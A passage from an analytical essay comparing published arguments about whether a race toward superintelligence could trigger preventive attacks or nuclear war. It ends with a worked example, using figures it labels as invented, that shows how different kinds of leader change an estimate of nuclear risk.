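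| Rendall and colleagues | Leaders who probably dismiss superintelligence | Science fiction, until the evidence is plain | Possibly as much as in the Cuban missile crisis | An evident intelligence explosion | Doubt that an attack would work, fear of nuclear war |
| *AI 2027* | A US president, China's leader and their AI advisers | Superintelligence will decide the contest | The president takes risks; China's leader mostly holds back | Theft, and fear of losing | Human restraint at first, then a bargain between AIs |
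| Geist and colleagues | Chinese leaders in a war over Taiwan | AGI plays no part | Possibly a lot if they are desperate | American strikes that seem to threaten their forces or regime | Careful American choice of targets |

*Summaries of each work's main case. RAND's prisoner's dilemma and Tan's model of AGI deployment have no row because their players cannot attack each other.*

Most of these works explain why a state might use force much more fully than why it would use nuclear weapons. Geist and colleagues study nuclear use directly, but in a war unrelated to AGI. In the other works, the usual path to nuclear use is sabotage followed by a widening war, but someone would still have to decide that using a nuclear weapon would improve the situation.

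When a leader might consider using nuclear weapons depends on the kind of leader. A calculating leader would consider it if the country seemed about to lose its retaliatory forces or cease to exist. A gambler might consider it as soon as a great loss seemed certain, and a ruler protecting a regime might do so before the country itself was in danger. A leader misled by a false report could also consider it. A leader who dismisses AGI would not use nuclear weapons to stop it, but could still use them in a conventional war.

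### Disagreements about AI and about leaders

Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about whether superintelligence could destroy China's missiles. Both expect governments to respond to military power and the prospect of retaliation, so proof that AI could track every hidden launcher would weaken Fearon's case without changing his assumptions about leaders.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about whether Chinese leaders who saw defeat coming would accept a deal or attack first. Better measurements of AI can't settle this, because the answer depends on whether those leaders would trust an American promise and how they would react to a loss.

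Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM disagree about how gradually AI will improve and about whether a state could ever trust a rival with superintelligence.

Patell and Guest compare views on how likely preventive conflict is, placing Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. The two groups probably differ more in their assumptions about leaders than about technology, because Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely even if AGI transforms the balance of power.

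Rendall and his colleagues argue that the same leader can be harmless one year and dangerous the next, because technical progress changes what the leader believes. A government's calm reaction to AI today is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave after a breakthrough.

### How likely is nuclear war?

Published analyses often describe the danger in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* calls the probability of war low in absolute terms, without separating nuclear war from other kinds. Rendall and his colleagues consider the effects of AGI on international relations very hard to predict. They do call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, but that claim rests on risk accumulating over time, not on AI. A constant 1 percent annual risk gives a 63 percent chance of failure over a century,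 but only about 5 percent over a five-year race.

Delaney estimates a 25 percent chance that MAIM is right as a forecast. This is not the probability of nuclear war, and Delaney reached it by multiplying personal estimates rather than by using data on past races.

A forecaster of nuclear war would also need to judge who will be in charge. Suppose one country nears decisive AI, and the forecaster divides the possible leaders of its rival as follows.

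| Kind of leader | Chance that this leader is in charge | Chance of nuclear war under this leader | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not believe in AGI | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Calculates for the country | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Gambles to avoid a loss or protect their rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Acts on badly mistaken intelligence | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

*Invented figures. Real leaders may combine several of these traits.*

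The total risk is about 1.8 percent, and more than four-fifths of it comes from kinds of leader who together have only a 15 percent chance of being in charge. If gamblers were twice as likely, and unbelievers less likely by the same number of percentage points, the total would rise to 2.8 percent. An estimate based only on the most likely kind of leader would be 0.1 percent.
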